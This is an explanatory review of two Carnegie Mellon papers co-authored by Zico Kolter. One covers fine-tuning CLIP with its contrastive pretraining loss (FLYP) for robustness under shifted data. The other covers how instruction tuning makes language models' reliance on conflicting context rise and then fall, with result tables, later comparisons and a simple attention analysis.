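# Zico Kolter's co-authored papers on fine-tuning: "Finetune like you pretrain" and "Context-parametric inversion"

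## Background: fine-tuning, shifted data and conflicting knowledge

Fine-tuning is further training of a machine-learning model that has already been pretrained. In pretraining, developers train the model on a very large, broad collection of data, such as text or captioned pictures from the internet. They then fine-tune it on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose, such as telling animal species apart or following a user's instructions. Both rounds of training work in much the same way. The model processes some examples, a formula called the loss measures how wrong its outputs are, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the loss.

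Fine-tuning usually raises the score a model's developers care about. But the weights it changes also hold what the model learned in pretraining, and a single score doesn't show what else has changed. Two papers from Carnegie Mellon University examine these other changes.

*Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) studied CLIP, a model that links images to text. Earlier research had found that ordinary fine-tuning improves CLIP on pictures like those in the fine-tuning set but makes it less reliable on other kinds. Fine-tuning CLIP with its pretraining loss, a method the paper calls FLYP, did better than ordinary fine-tuning on both. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) studied language models, the systems behind chatbots. It measured how often a model answers from user-supplied text that contradicts what the model learned in pretraining.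 During fine-tuning, this rate first rose and then fell, while scores on standard benchmarks kept rising.

### The papers and their authors

Sachin Goyal, the first author, wrote "Finetune like you pretrain" with Ananya Kumar, Sankalp Garg, Zico Kolter and Aditi Raghunathan. Kumar was at Stanford University and had led earlier work on how fine-tuning affects accuracy on unfamiliar data. The others were at Carnegie Mellon, and Kolter was also affiliated with the Bosch Center for AI. The preprint dates from December 2022, and the paper appeared in June 2023 in the proceedings of CVPR, a major computer vision conference.

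Goyal and Christina Baek are equal first authors of the language-model paper, "Context-parametric inversion," according to the project's website. The other authors are Kolter and Raghunathan, and all four are at Carnegie Mellon. The preprint came out in October 2024, and the paper was an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

"Context-parametric inversion" circulates under two subtitles, which can mislead anyone searching for it. Goyal and colleagues published it in the conference proceedings as "Why Instruction Finetuning May Not Actually Improve Context Reliance". The later version of the preprint replaces "May Not Actually Improve" with "Can Worsen", and one of the conference's own pages also uses that wording. The newer subtitle is more direct about the finding that context reliance rises at first but starts to decline quite early in training.

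Kolter co-authored both papers but is not the first author of either. Machine learning papers customarily list the people who did most of the work first, so the claims in these two are the teams' rather than his personally. As of December 2026, he is a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University and heads its Machine Learning Department, according to his university profile, *Zico Kolter*. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company OpenAI, and chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, as the foundation stated in September 2026. He is a non-voting observer on the company's own board, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

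CLIP is an OpenAI model, but neither paper is OpenAI work. "Finetune like you pretrain", the paper that uses CLIP, came out twenty months before OpenAI announced Kolter's appointment to its board in August 2024.

### Familiar data and shifted data

Suppose a wildlife project fine-tunes a model to identify species in photographs from automatic cameras in a forest. Each camera stays in one place, so its photographs share a background, an angle and a certain kind of light. The model's accuracy on new photographs from the same cameras is its in-distribution (ID) accuracy, meaning accuracy on data like the fine-tuning data. Its accuracy on photographs from cameras not used in fine-tuning is its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Both tests cover the same species, but the surroundings differ, so a model that relies on them, for example by associating a particular fallen log with deer, will do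 worse on photographs from a new camera.

The example resembles iWildCam, a dataset used in "Finetune like you pretrain". It contains animal pictures in 182 classes, and its ID and OOD parts differ in camera, background and illumination. Another dataset in the paper contains satellite images, which the model has to sort into 62 categories such as "hospital", and its parts differ in time and continent. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million images in 1,000 categories, researchers have built separate shifted test sets, including one that replaces photographs with sketches.

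The team chose the training settings, and when to stop training, by ID accuracy alone, and kept all the OOD data for the final evaluation. If they had picked the settings that did best on the new cameras, those cameras would in effect have become part of the training, and the OOD accuracy would be a poor guide to performance on the next unfamiliar camera.

In this research, robustness means staying accurate when the data shift naturally, for example from one camera to another. Kolter is better known for work on adversarial robustness, which is resistance to inputs that somebody has deliberately altered to make the model fail, such as an image with pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Carnegie Mellon University credits him with the first methods for building deep-learning models with guaranteed robustness, meaning a mathematical proof that no alteration below a certain size can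 change the model's answer. His team also showed in 2023 that an automated search can find inputs that bypass language models' safeguards.

The two papers here concern ordinary variation in data and, for language models, ordinary disagreement between a document and the model's memory. For example, pictures from a new wildlife camera may have a completely different background, though nobody has tampered with them. There is usually no bound on how large such a change may be, so a guarantee about small pixel changes is of little help. The papers' results are not evidence about how well a model withstands an attack.

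### CLIP and two ways to train it

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. Each list is called an embedding and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. OpenAI pretrained the two encoders together on pictures and their captions, so that the arrows for a picture and its caption point in nearly the same direction.

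Once the encoders are aligned in this way, the model can sort pictures into categories without being trained on those categories, which is called zero-shot classification. To separate dogs from cats and horses, one runs the sentences "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a horse" through the text encoder and the picture through the image encoder. The answer is the sentence whose embedding is closest to the picture's. Adding a category requires only a new sentence, though in practice people write several for each category ("a photo of a small dog" and so on) and combine the results, since the exact wording affects the outcome.

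Zero-shot classifiers reach reasonable accuracy on many tasks, and Goyal and colleagues describe their robustness to many common shifts as impressive. But that accuracy may be too low for someone who needs to find tumour tissue on a microscope slide or distinguish 196 models of car. Such a user will probably have some labelled images, perhaps only a handful, and will want to fine-tune the classifier. The usual way of fine-tuning raises in-distribution (ID) accuracy but loses some of the zero-shot model's robustness.

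The usual method uses cross-entropy loss, the standard objective for classification. The user fixes a list of classes and gives the model one output for each. For each training picture, the model divides its probability among the classes, and the loss is large when the correct class receives little of it. Training raises the probability of the correct class and lowers that of the others. The loss does not depend on what the class names mean, so replacing "zebra" with "class 17" would not change the formula.

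CLIP's pretraining used a contrastive loss, which has no fixed list of classes. The model receives a batch of pictures with their captions, for instance a dog, a bicycle, a bowl of soup and a lighthouse. The loss falls when the dog picture's embedding moves towards the embedding of its own caption and away from those of the other three captions. It also falls when each caption's embedding moves towards that of its own picture and away from those of the other three pictures. The next batch contains different examples, so it may contrast a dog with a wolf and a sofa instead.

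The two losses are more similar than this suggests. As Goyal and colleagues point out, one can view the contrastive loss as a classification task that matches each picture to one of the captions in the batch, with the captions as the possible classes, and each caption to one of the pictures in the same way. The difference is that under the contrastive loss, the classes for a picture are sentences that the text encoder has processed, and they vary from batch to batch.

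Goyal and colleagues argue that the choice of fine-tuning loss should take into account how the model was pretrained. The pretraining loss shaped the model's embeddings, and switching to cross-entropy, the seemingly obvious choice because it is the standard loss for classifiers, may disturb them in ways that the in-distribution (ID) score does not measure. This intuition is plausible but needs testing, since fine-tuning with cross-entropy and fine-tuning with the pretraining loss differ in several respects besides the formula.

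### Instruction tuning and the capital of Afghanistan

A language model is pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. This makes it good at continuing text, but not necessarily at answering questions. Given a question, it may produce more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and good responses.

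Developers of language models normally use the same loss, cross-entropy on the next word, for both pretraining and fine-tuning, but this does not prevent side effects. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) warn in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* that instruction tuning can make a model forget abilities it acquired in pretraining. Since the loss is the same in both stages, the composition of the fine-tuning data is the natural place to look for a cause.

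An instruction-tuned model can draw on two sources of information when it answers a factual question. Its parametric knowledge is what it learned in training and stores in its weights, also called parameters. The context is the text supplied with the question, such as a news article, a contract or web search results. Usually the two agree, or only one contains relevant information. Instruction-tuning datasets typically mix examples with and without a context, according to *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, a 2026 conference paper, so a model is trained to use both.

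A knowledge conflict arises when the context and the model's parametric knowledge give different answers. To create one, Goyal and colleagues wrote a short passage in which an earthquake in 2030 largely destroys Kabul and the Afghan government moves the capital to Herat. The model reads the passage and then a question asking for the capital of Afghanistan. The answer from the context is "Herat", and the answer from memory is "Kabul".

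The move to Herat is invented so that the answer shows whether the model used the passage or its own knowledge. If the passage had named Kabul as the capital, both sources would have led to the same answer. Over many such questions, the share of answers that follow the context is the model's context reliance, which the paper calls counterfactual accuracy. An answer counts as accurate here if it matches the passage, even though it is false in the real world.

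People often give language models documents that are newer or more specific than the training data, such as this year's tax rules or a company's refund policy. A model that answers from memory in such a case will give a fluent but outdated answer, and the user who supplied the right document may not notice. Models should also distrust some documents, and Goyal and colleagues accept that the best balance between context and memory depends on the application. They measure which source a model follows without judging which it should have followed.

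"Context-parametric inversion" explains the model's choice partly through attention, the mechanism by which a transformer (the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models) combines information from different words. At each position, the transformer gives the available words numerical weights and mixes in their information in proportion to those weights. In the example, a large weight on "Herat" in the passage favours the new capital, while a large weight on "Afghanistan" in the question favours Kabul, because the model learned to associate those two names during pretraining.

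In the first part of instruction tuning, measurements show the balance shifting towards Herat. One would expect this shift, and expect it to last, because instruction tuning is meant to make a model respond to the text in front of it.

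## Fine-tuning CLIP with its pretraining loss

Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet raises CLIP's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 68.3% to 81.4%, but lowers its average accuracy on five shifted test sets from 58.7% to 54.8%. These figures are for ViT-B/16, the CLIP model that Goyal and colleagues used for most of their tests. Accuracy improves on one of the five sets, ImageNet-V2, which is a fresh collection of the same kind of picture. It falls on the other four, which contain artistic renditions, sketches, objects in odd positions and photographs that earlier models got wrong.

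Two earlier remedies kept the cross-entropy loss but changed the training procedure. Kumar and colleagues introduced the first, LP-FT, in 2022. LP-FT freezes the image encoder and trains only the classifier's last layer, which turns the image embedding into a score for each class. It then trains the whole model. The reasoning is that if the last layer starts out fitting the task badly, the first updates will change the encoder to compensate, distorting what it learned in pretraining.

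The second remedy is weight averaging (WiSE-FT), which Wortsman and colleagues proposed in 2021. It mixes each weight of the fine-tuned model with the corresponding weight of the original, in proportions α and 1 − α, and needs no further training. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) measured its effect on the image embeddings, using a similarity index that equals 1 when two sets of embeddings have the same geometry. Similarity to the original model was only 0.40 after ordinary fine-tuning, and weight averaging raised it to 0.83.

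### How FLYP trains the model

FLYP replaces the loss itself. For each batch of labelled pictures, the procedure is:

1. Turn each label into a caption by putting the class name into a randomly chosen template, such as "a photo of a zebra" or "a painting of a zebra".
2. Run the pictures through the image encoder and the captions through the text encoder, and score every picture against every caption.
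3. Compute the contrastive loss from these scores.
4. Update the weights of both encoders to reduce the loss.

For a batch of B pictures, write s<sub>ij</sub> for the score of picture i with caption j. The loss is then

$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{s_{ij}}}-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first term compares each picture with all the captions, and the second compares each caption with all the pictures. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, divided by a small number called the temperature. Goyal and colleagues leave the temperature out of their formula, but *StarFT* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) includes it. Without the temperature, no score could exceed 1, and the loss would differ little between good and poor matches.

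After training, the model classifies the same way a zero-shot model does, so it can still take new categories described in words. Ordinary fine-tuning removes this ability because it replaces the text encoder with a last layer whose categories are fixed.

Goyal and colleagues claim that this naive method beats more elaborate ones. They don't present it as new, since others had used close variants.

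### Duplicate captions in a batch

CLIP's pretraining captions were mostly different from one another, but in FLYP two zebra pictures in one batch may both carry the caption "a photo of a zebra". When this happens, the loss treats the second picture's caption as a wrong answer for the first picture.

Suppose a batch contains two zebra pictures with identical captions and one truck picture, and the first zebra picture scores 2 with each zebra caption and 0 with the truck caption. The picture's part of the loss is −log(e²/(e² + e² + 1)), or 0.76. Most of that loss doesn't reflect a mistake, because the two identical captions have to share the probability, so even a perfect model could not get below log 2, about 0.69. Masking the duplicate caption, which means leaving it out of the sum, reduces the loss to −log(e²/(e² + 1)), or 0.13.

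Masking lowered accuracy by 1.3 points when Goyal and colleagues tried it on PatchCamelyon, a two-class task of detecting tumour tissue in microscope images. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning should copy pretraining exactly, even where doing so seems wasteful.

The accuracy lost with masking is weaker evidence than it looks, because masking also changes the balance between the two classes. "Finetune like you pretrain" used one caption per class on this dataset and batches of 256, so a balanced batch contains each caption about 128 times. Without masking, the loss for each picture compares 128 copies of the right caption with 128 copies of the wrong one. The 128 adds only a constant, so this part of the loss reduces to ordinary two-class cross-entropy. Masking removes the duplicates of the right caption but leaves all 128 copies of the wrong one, and that imbalance alone might account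 for the lost accuracy.

### Results on ImageNet and other tasks

Goyal and colleagues searched over learning rates and other settings separately for each method and averaged the main results over five runs. For weight averaging, they tried ten values of α and kept the one with the best in-distribution (ID) validation accuracy. The ImageNet results, in per cent, were:

| Method | ID | OOD | ID, with averaging | OOD, with averaging |
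|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 58.7 | – | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.4 | 54.8 | 82.5 | 61.3 |
| LP-FT | 81.8 | 60.5 | 82.1 | 61.8 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.2 | 82.9 | 63.2 |

FLYP has the best ID accuracy in both settings. It beats LP-FT on out-of-distribution (OOD) data only with averaging. Without averaging, LP-FT is level or slightly ahead. Ordinary fine-tuning with averaging also beats FLYP without averaging on OOD data, with almost the same ID accuracy.

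Despite its higher OOD average, plain FLYP does worse than the zero-shot model on ImageNet-R, the set of artistic renditions. It scores 71.4% against 77.7%, and weight averaging only raises this to 76.0%. Plain FLYP's lead in the OOD average comes largely from ImageNet-V2, the set most like the training data, where it gains 11 points. On the other four sets it averages about 57.0%, slightly below the zero-shot model's 57.9%. Plain FLYP therefore avoids most of the damage that ordinary fine-tuning does, but it doesn't make CLIP consistently more robust. Weight averaging raises the average on those four sets to 60.5%, which is better than the zero-shot model.

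The wildlife-camera benchmark iWildCam uses the macro F1 score, which gives rare species as much weight as common ones. FLYP scored 52.2 on familiar cameras and 35.6 on new ones, compared with 49.7 and 34.7 for LP-FT. The gain on familiar cameras is clear, but the gain on new ones is smaller than the margin of error of 1.2 points. With averaging, FLYP reached 37.1 on new cameras and LP-FT 35.7. A larger CLIP model fine-tuned with FLYP scored 59.9 on familiar cameras and 46.0 on new ones, the highest published result at the time. The previous best result, 57.6 and 43.3, came from combining more than 70 fine-tuned models, though FLYP's model was a slightly different version that takes larger images.

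FLYP also helped when labelled data were scarce. In one task, the model has to classify pictures of written sentences as positive or negative. With 32 training examples, FLYP averaged 68.0% accuracy over 50 repeated runs, against 63.6% for LP-FT and 60.5% for the zero-shot model. With four examples, FLYP was only slightly ahead of ordinary fine-tuning, at 61.3% against 61.1%.

### What the ablations rule out

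Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, FLYP uses CLIP's pretraining loss, trains the text encoder, takes account of the meaning of class names and varies the captions. Goyal and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that change one ingredient at a time, to see which of these differences matters.

Training both encoders with cross-entropy, using the caption embeddings as the last layer, gave much worse results than FLYP on ImageNet. On iWildCam, the results were 2 points lower ID and 0.6 lower OOD. Training the text encoder and using the class names therefore don't fully explain FLYP's gain. The contrastive loss isn't enough by itself either, since freezing the text encoder lowered the iWildCam results by 2.5 points ID and 1.3 OOD.

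FLYP reached the same ImageNet accuracy with one caption template as with 80, before averaging. Adding cross-entropy to its loss with equal weight lowered iWildCam scores by 2.6 points ID and 0.5 points OOD. On satellite images, the same change raised ID accuracy by half a point but lowered OOD accuracy by 1.3 points.

Goyal and colleagues conclude from this that no single change accounts for the gain, which seems to come from matching pretraining exactly. They connect this to another paper from 2022, *Test-time adaptation via conjugate pseudo-labels*, by Goyal, Sun, Raghunathan and Kolter, which found that the best loss for adapting a classifier to unlabelled test data depends on the loss used to train it.

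The ablations rule out some rival explanations, but they don't fully support the conclusion because they don't show how matching the loss would protect accuracy. The match is also far from exact. FLYP's captions come from templates, and its batches contain 256 or 512 images, compared with about 32,000 in CLIP's pretraining. Halving FLYP's batch size lowered its OOD accuracy on ImageNet by a point. Goyal and colleagues call understanding the effect "an open challenge".

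### Later methods and new comparisons

FLYP soon became a baseline for other methods and a component of some. *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2023) introduced CaRot, which adds two terms to FLYP's loss. One keeps the dimensions of the image embedding distinct, and the other trains the model to agree with a slowly moving average of itself. CaRot averaged 62.6% accuracy on the five shifted ImageNet sets, compared with 59.4% for FLYP.

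Oh and colleagues also examined calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On shifted pictures, the average gap between the two was 0.07 for the zero-shot model, 0.18 for FLYP and 0.22 for ordinary fine-tuning. A FLYP model is right more often than the original CLIP on these sets, but its confidence is a much poorer guide to when it is right, which matters if the model is meant to pass doubtful cases to a person.

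Kim and colleagues designed StarFT to make fine-tuned models rely less on image backgrounds. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with FLYP and tested it on Waterbirds, a dataset in which some land birds appear over water and some water birds over land. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background fell from 25.9% for the original CLIP to 21.5%. StarFT adds captions that mention an irrelevant background, such as a beach, and keeps the model's responses to them close to the original's. This raised accuracy on the hardest combination to 40.2%. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), a broader study, found that FLYP improved results on images that vary in pattern but worsened them on images where the object appears larger.

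By 2026 FLYP was well behind the best methods. The figures below, for ViT-B/16, come from a comparison by Morelli and colleagues, who took the earlier methods' scores from previous papers. The OOD column averages four shifted ImageNet sets and leaves out the one with objects in odd positions.

| Method | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 |
| FLYP, without averaging | 82.6 | 60.6 |
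| CaRot | 83.1 | 63.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with weight averaging | 81.7 | 64.4 |
| StarFT | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| Cross-entropy with a penalty on changed embeddings | 82.8 | 64.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning does better in later comparisons than it did in 2022, so FLYP's advantage over it is smaller. Goyal and colleagues originally reported an OOD gain of 5.4 points. Oh and colleagues found a gain of 1.9 points when they reran both methods, and Yuan, Meng and colleagues found 2.2 in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025). Much of the original gain may therefore have come from a weak baseline.

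The rerun by Yuan and colleagues is the least favourable to FLYP. FLYP scored 82.3% ID but 56.3% OOD, below the zero-shot model's 59.4%. On ResNet-50, an older type of image encoder, it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning on both measures. Yuan and colleagues used the same training settings for every method and half the original batch size on ImageNet. Based on the earlier test of batch size, the smaller batch probably explains a point of the OOD drop, but not all of it.

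### Does matching pretraining explain the gain?

The last row of the table counts against the idea that the fine-tuning loss must exactly match the pretraining loss. For that method, Morelli and colleagues trained with cross-entropy, left the text encoder unchanged and added a penalty equal to the squared distance between an image's new embedding and its original one. These are departures from CLIP's pretraining that FLYP avoids, yet the method beats plain FLYP by almost 4 points OOD. Perhaps keeping the embeddings close to their original values protects accuracy, and matching the loss is only one rather weak way to do that.

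Two results suggest, however, that the contrastive loss contributes something of its own. On iWildCam, where the zero-shot model performs poorly and has more to learn, FLYP scored 36.6 on new cameras and the penalty method scored 34.7. When Oh and colleagues added the same self-agreement term to both losses, the contrastive version reached 62.3% on shifted ImageNet data and the cross-entropy version reached 60.7%.

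FLYP copies CLIP's pretraining loss but not its pretraining data. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in a paper also titled *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, tested the effects of loss and data separately in adversarial fine-tuning, which trains a model on deliberately altered images so that it learns to resist such attacks. They trained CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet and measured accuracy under attack, averaged over 14 other datasets. Cross-entropy gave 32.2% and plain FLYP 31.2%, so changing the loss did not help. Contrastive training on a million image-text pairs from the web gave 34.9%.

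Richer text seems to account for most of that improvement. Xing and colleagues also had another AI model write a description of each ImageNet picture. Training on these descriptions, with extra penalties that keep the model close to the original, gave 36.9%, compared with 37.7% for web pairs and 33.9% for class labels with cross-entropy and a similar penalty. A template gives every dog the same caption, while a description may mention the grass, the collar and the ball. Training the text encoder as well made results worse here, the opposite of what Goyal and colleagues had found, possibly because the attacks alter only the images.

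Fine-tuning can fail even when it reuses both the loss and the data from pretraining. In *Tune-Up Open-Weight CLIP*, Mehta, Chen and colleagues (2026) continued CLIP's contrastive training on image-text pairs from the web to improve the model in general. ImageNet accuracy dropped sharply in the first pass through the data, even when they used the pretraining data. They trace the drop to the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, which relies on running averages of earlier gradients (the directions in which to adjust the weights). A new training run has to start these averages from scratch, and their analysis shows that the number of steps needed grows with the error in the starting values. They therefore rebuild the averages with the weights frozen before resuming training.

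Mehta and colleagues also changed the loss so that it stops pushing wrong captions away once the right one leads by a set margin. This reduces the harm from captions that mean nearly the same as the right one, a milder form of FLYP's duplicate problem. This departure from the pretraining loss made the model better at finding the right picture for a text and the right text for a picture, while maintaining zero-shot accuracy.

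The nearest thing to a theory of FLYP is a bound that Oh and colleagues proved on errors under shifted data. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the training set grows, it has the form

$$\text{OOD calibration error}\;\le\;\text{ID calibration error}+\frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}}+\Delta$$

Here d is the number of dimensions in the embedding, σ<sub>min</sub> is small when some of those dimensions largely repeat one another, and Δ is the lowest combined error any single model could reach on familiar and shifted data. The same bound applies to classification error after an adjustment for how decisive the predictions are. The bound holds under strong assumptions, including that every dimension has the same distribution in both kinds of data.

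FLYP's results are consistent with the first term of the bound. Its ID calibration error was 0.064, against 0.088 for ordinary fine-tuning, and it did better on shifted data. LP-FT had an even lower ID calibration error, 0.051, and did slightly better than FLYP on shifted data. But the theorem doesn't explain why contrastive training should improve calibration, and the plain contrastive loss has no term specifically to raise σ<sub>min</sub>, so CaRot adds one. The bound can help predict which fine-tuned models will do well on new data, but it doesn't show that FLYP's advantage comes from matching the pretraining loss.

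## How instruction tuning can weaken reliance on context

Instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so a change of loss can't explain the drop in reliance on context that Goyal and colleagues found in language models. They found the drop by testing their models repeatedly during training. Comparing each model only before and after training could have missed it, since a model can end up about as reliant on context as it was at the start.

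### Models, data and tests

The team tuned three open models, Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B, each with about seven billion weights. All date from 2023 and are small by current standards. The training data came from three public instruction sets, TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca. According to *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), which introduced TULU, it combines collections written by people with others generated by OpenAI's models. UltraChat consists of instructional conversations, and Alpaca of short tasks, about 30% of which come with a context.

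Training lasted up to two epochs, or passes through the data. Every 50 weight updates, the team measured context reliance and ran four standard benchmarks covering arithmetic problems, general knowledge, reading comprehension and science reasoning. They chose between two learning rates, which set the size of each update, by benchmark score alone. Developers commonly choose settings this way, so the side effect does not come from an unusual configuration.

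"Context-parametric inversion" measures context reliance on three sets of conflicts between the context and what the model has memorized. The first contains altered biographies. In one, Enrico Fermi is born in Vinci in 1452 and paints the "Mona Lisa", and the model has to name the painting's artist. The second contains invented world facts, such as the Afghan government's move to Herat. The third uses famous quotations. For example, the model has to write a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", although the memorized ending is "fonder".

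The way a passage presents a false fact affects whether models accept it. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) found that models mostly answered from memory when researchers replaced the right name with a random one, but readily accepted a false passage written to be coherent. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) found a similar effect when comparing models before and after instruction tuning. A model may therefore reject a clumsy passage because it is clumsy. The Herat passage avoids this problem by giving a reason for the move, but the Fermi biography is Leonardo da Vinci's life with another famous man's name in it, so a model has good reason to reject it.

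The quotations don't have this weakness, because they don't require the model to accept anything false. They come from Memo Trap, a set of 936 items that won a prize in a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that human checkers agreed with the intended answer on every sampled item. A model that writes "fonder" has failed to follow a clear instruction, and nobody could defend the answer as scepticism about a dubious document.

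### The rise and fall of context reliance

When the team tuned Llama2-7B on TULU, its context reliance rose from about 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%. Its average score on the standard benchmarks kept improving during the fall. On the invented world facts, context reliance rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. The decline began within the first epoch, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would miss some of the benchmark gains.

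The inversion isn't specific to one model or dataset. The preprint's appendix plots six of the nine possible pairings of model and instruction set and reports the inversion in all six. These pairings include every model and every instruction set at least once.

Most of these runs used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. To check that LoRA was not responsible, Goyal and colleagues repeated the TULU experiment with all of Llama2-7B's weights trainable, and context reliance again rose and then fell. The fall was similar when they added an explicit request to answer only from the context, so it doesn't seem to come from ambiguity in the prompt about which source to use.

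The preprint also shows two larger commercial models, both 2024 versions of ChatGPT, making this kind of mistake. In one case the model answered "Kahlo" when the article it had been told to rely on gave "Klimt". The team couldn't observe these models during training, so the examples don't show that instruction tuning caused the error.

### Which training examples cause the fall

Instruction tuning can make a model more likely to answer from memory in general, including about facts that the tuning data did not contain. Training on the fact that Paris is the capital of France should make a model more likely to say "Paris" when a passage says "Lyon", so Goyal and colleagues removed the roughly 5% of Alpaca's examples that mention a country or a capital. They tuned Llama2-7B on the rest and tested it on altered capitals. Context reliance still rose and then fell.

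The team also tested whether the fall occurs because the data contain too few examples with a context. Most Alpaca tasks have none, and many ask only for a fact the model must recall. The fall remained when the team kept only the examples with a context, about 30% of the set. They also tuned on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset that should teach a model to use the passage, since the passage always contains the answer word for word. The fall remained there too.

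The explanation that held up involves training examples whose context the model doesn't need. Suppose the instruction asks which country Lionel Messi plays for, and the context is an overview of his career. The model can answer from memory, so the example does little to teach it to read the overview. Goyal and colleagues call such an example non-context-critical. If the instruction instead asks for a team's top five players according to a table of scores, the model can't answer without the table, so the example is context-critical.

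The context can also become unnecessary partway through a response. In training, the model predicts each word given the correct earlier words. If the context names a country and the task is to list its five top goalscorers, the first name reveals the country, so the model can predict the other four without using the context.

To separate the two kinds of example, the team hid the contexts and measured how well the model could predict each response. They then removed the 25% of examples with the most predictable responses. After that, the model's reliance on context, as tested on the invented world facts, barely fell during tuning on Alpaca. Applying the same filter to SQuAD eliminated the fall on the altered capitals.

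The model tuned on filtered Alpaca did worse on the standard benchmarks than the one tuned on the full set. The preprint doesn't report a comparison with a run that had a random 25% of the data removed, which would show how much of the effect comes from having less data. The experiment with context-only Alpaca partly fills this gap. The fall remained even with about 70% of the data removed, so a smaller dataset alone seems unlikely to prevent it.

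The filter measures how predictable a response is without the context, but not why. A response may be predictable because the model has already learned the fact, because it is formulaic or because it mostly repeats the instruction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that easily predicted examples cause the fall, but weaker evidence that they do so because their contexts repeat what the model has already learned.

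### Why training can push a model away from a correct context

Instruction tuning can reduce a model's reliance on context. This is puzzling because the context in ordinary instruction data is nearly always right, so a model is rarely penalised for following it. Goyal and colleagues argue that this happens because training keeps raising the probability of the correct answer, and sometimes the model's memory supports that answer more strongly than the context does.

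"Context-parametric inversion" analyzes this effect in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, the component that distributes attention over the input. The model reads three tokens, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital", and has to answer "Bangkok". "Bangkok" is the context, "Thailand" is the subject of the question and "capital" is the relation. The model divides its attention between the context and the subject. Each of them supports each possible answer to some degree, and the answer's score is the average of the two levels of support, weighted by attention.

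If the model learned in pretraining that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, the subject strongly supports "Bangkok", and the example is non-context-critical. In a context-critical example, the subject doesn't favour any answer, and only the context points to the right one.

Write a<sub>c</sub> and a<sub>s</sub> for the attention on the context and on the subject, u<sub>c</sub> and u<sub>s</sub> for the support each lends to the correct answer, and p for the probability the model gives that answer. Apart from a constant factor, one training example pushes attention towards the context by

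$$\text{push}=a_c\,a_s\,(u_c-u_s)\,(1-p)$$

A negative push moves attention towards the subject. The push's direction depends only on whether the context or the subject supports the correct answer more strongly. The push is small if the model already gives the answer a high probability, because 1 − p is then small. It is also small if nearly all the attention is already in one place, because a<sub>c</sub> or a<sub>s</sub> is close to zero.

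Suppose there are 20 rival answers, each with a score of 0. In a context-critical example, suppose the context's support for the correct answer is 3 and the subject's is 0. In a non-context-critical example, the values are 3 and 5. If attention is divided equally between the two, the correct answer in the context-critical example scores 1.5. Its probability is e<sup>1.5</sup>/(e<sup>1.5</sup> + 20), or 0.18, and the push is 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 × 0.82, or +0.61. The table gives the results for both kinds of example, at the start and after attention has shifted towards the context.

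| Stage | Example | Attention on context | Probability of answer | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Context-critical | 0.50 | 0.18 | +0.61 |
| Start | Non-context-critical | 0.50 | 0.73 | −0.13 |
| Later | Context-critical | 0.99 | 0.49 | +0.015 |
| Later | Non-context-critical | 0.70 | 0.65 | −0.15 |

If the data contain equal numbers of context-critical and non-context-critical examples, the average push on attention is +0.24 at the start, which moves it towards the context, and later −0.07, which moves it back towards the subject. The context is right in every example, but the non-context-critical ones still push attention towards the subject because the subject supports the same answer more strongly.

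Goyal and colleagues summarise this as a change in which examples have the larger loss. Context-critical examples start with a high loss and dominate the early updates, but once the model has learned to read the context, the other examples dominate. In the worked example, however, the context-critical example's push almost disappears mainly because there is hardly any attention left to move. The product of the two attention values falls from 0.25 to 0.01, while the error, 1 − p, falls only from 0.82 to 0.51. The paper's proof also relies on this saturation of attention, and would hold even if the error on context-critical examples had not fallen at all.

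The model also explains the result with the altered capitals. It assumes that all context embeddings share a common component, as do all subject embeddings, so a shift of attention learned from one example carries over to others, including facts that never appear in the tuning data. The paper proves that when the context conflicts with a memorised fact, the probability of the context's answer relative to the memorised one rises with the first update and falls with the second.

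Two further results suggest that real instruction data would make the model rely even more on memory. Adding an example of pure recall, with no context, increases attention on the subject. If training can also change the value weights, which determine what each token contributes to the answer, the model begins to memorise the answers to context-critical examples, so with enough repetition these examples can become non-context-critical.

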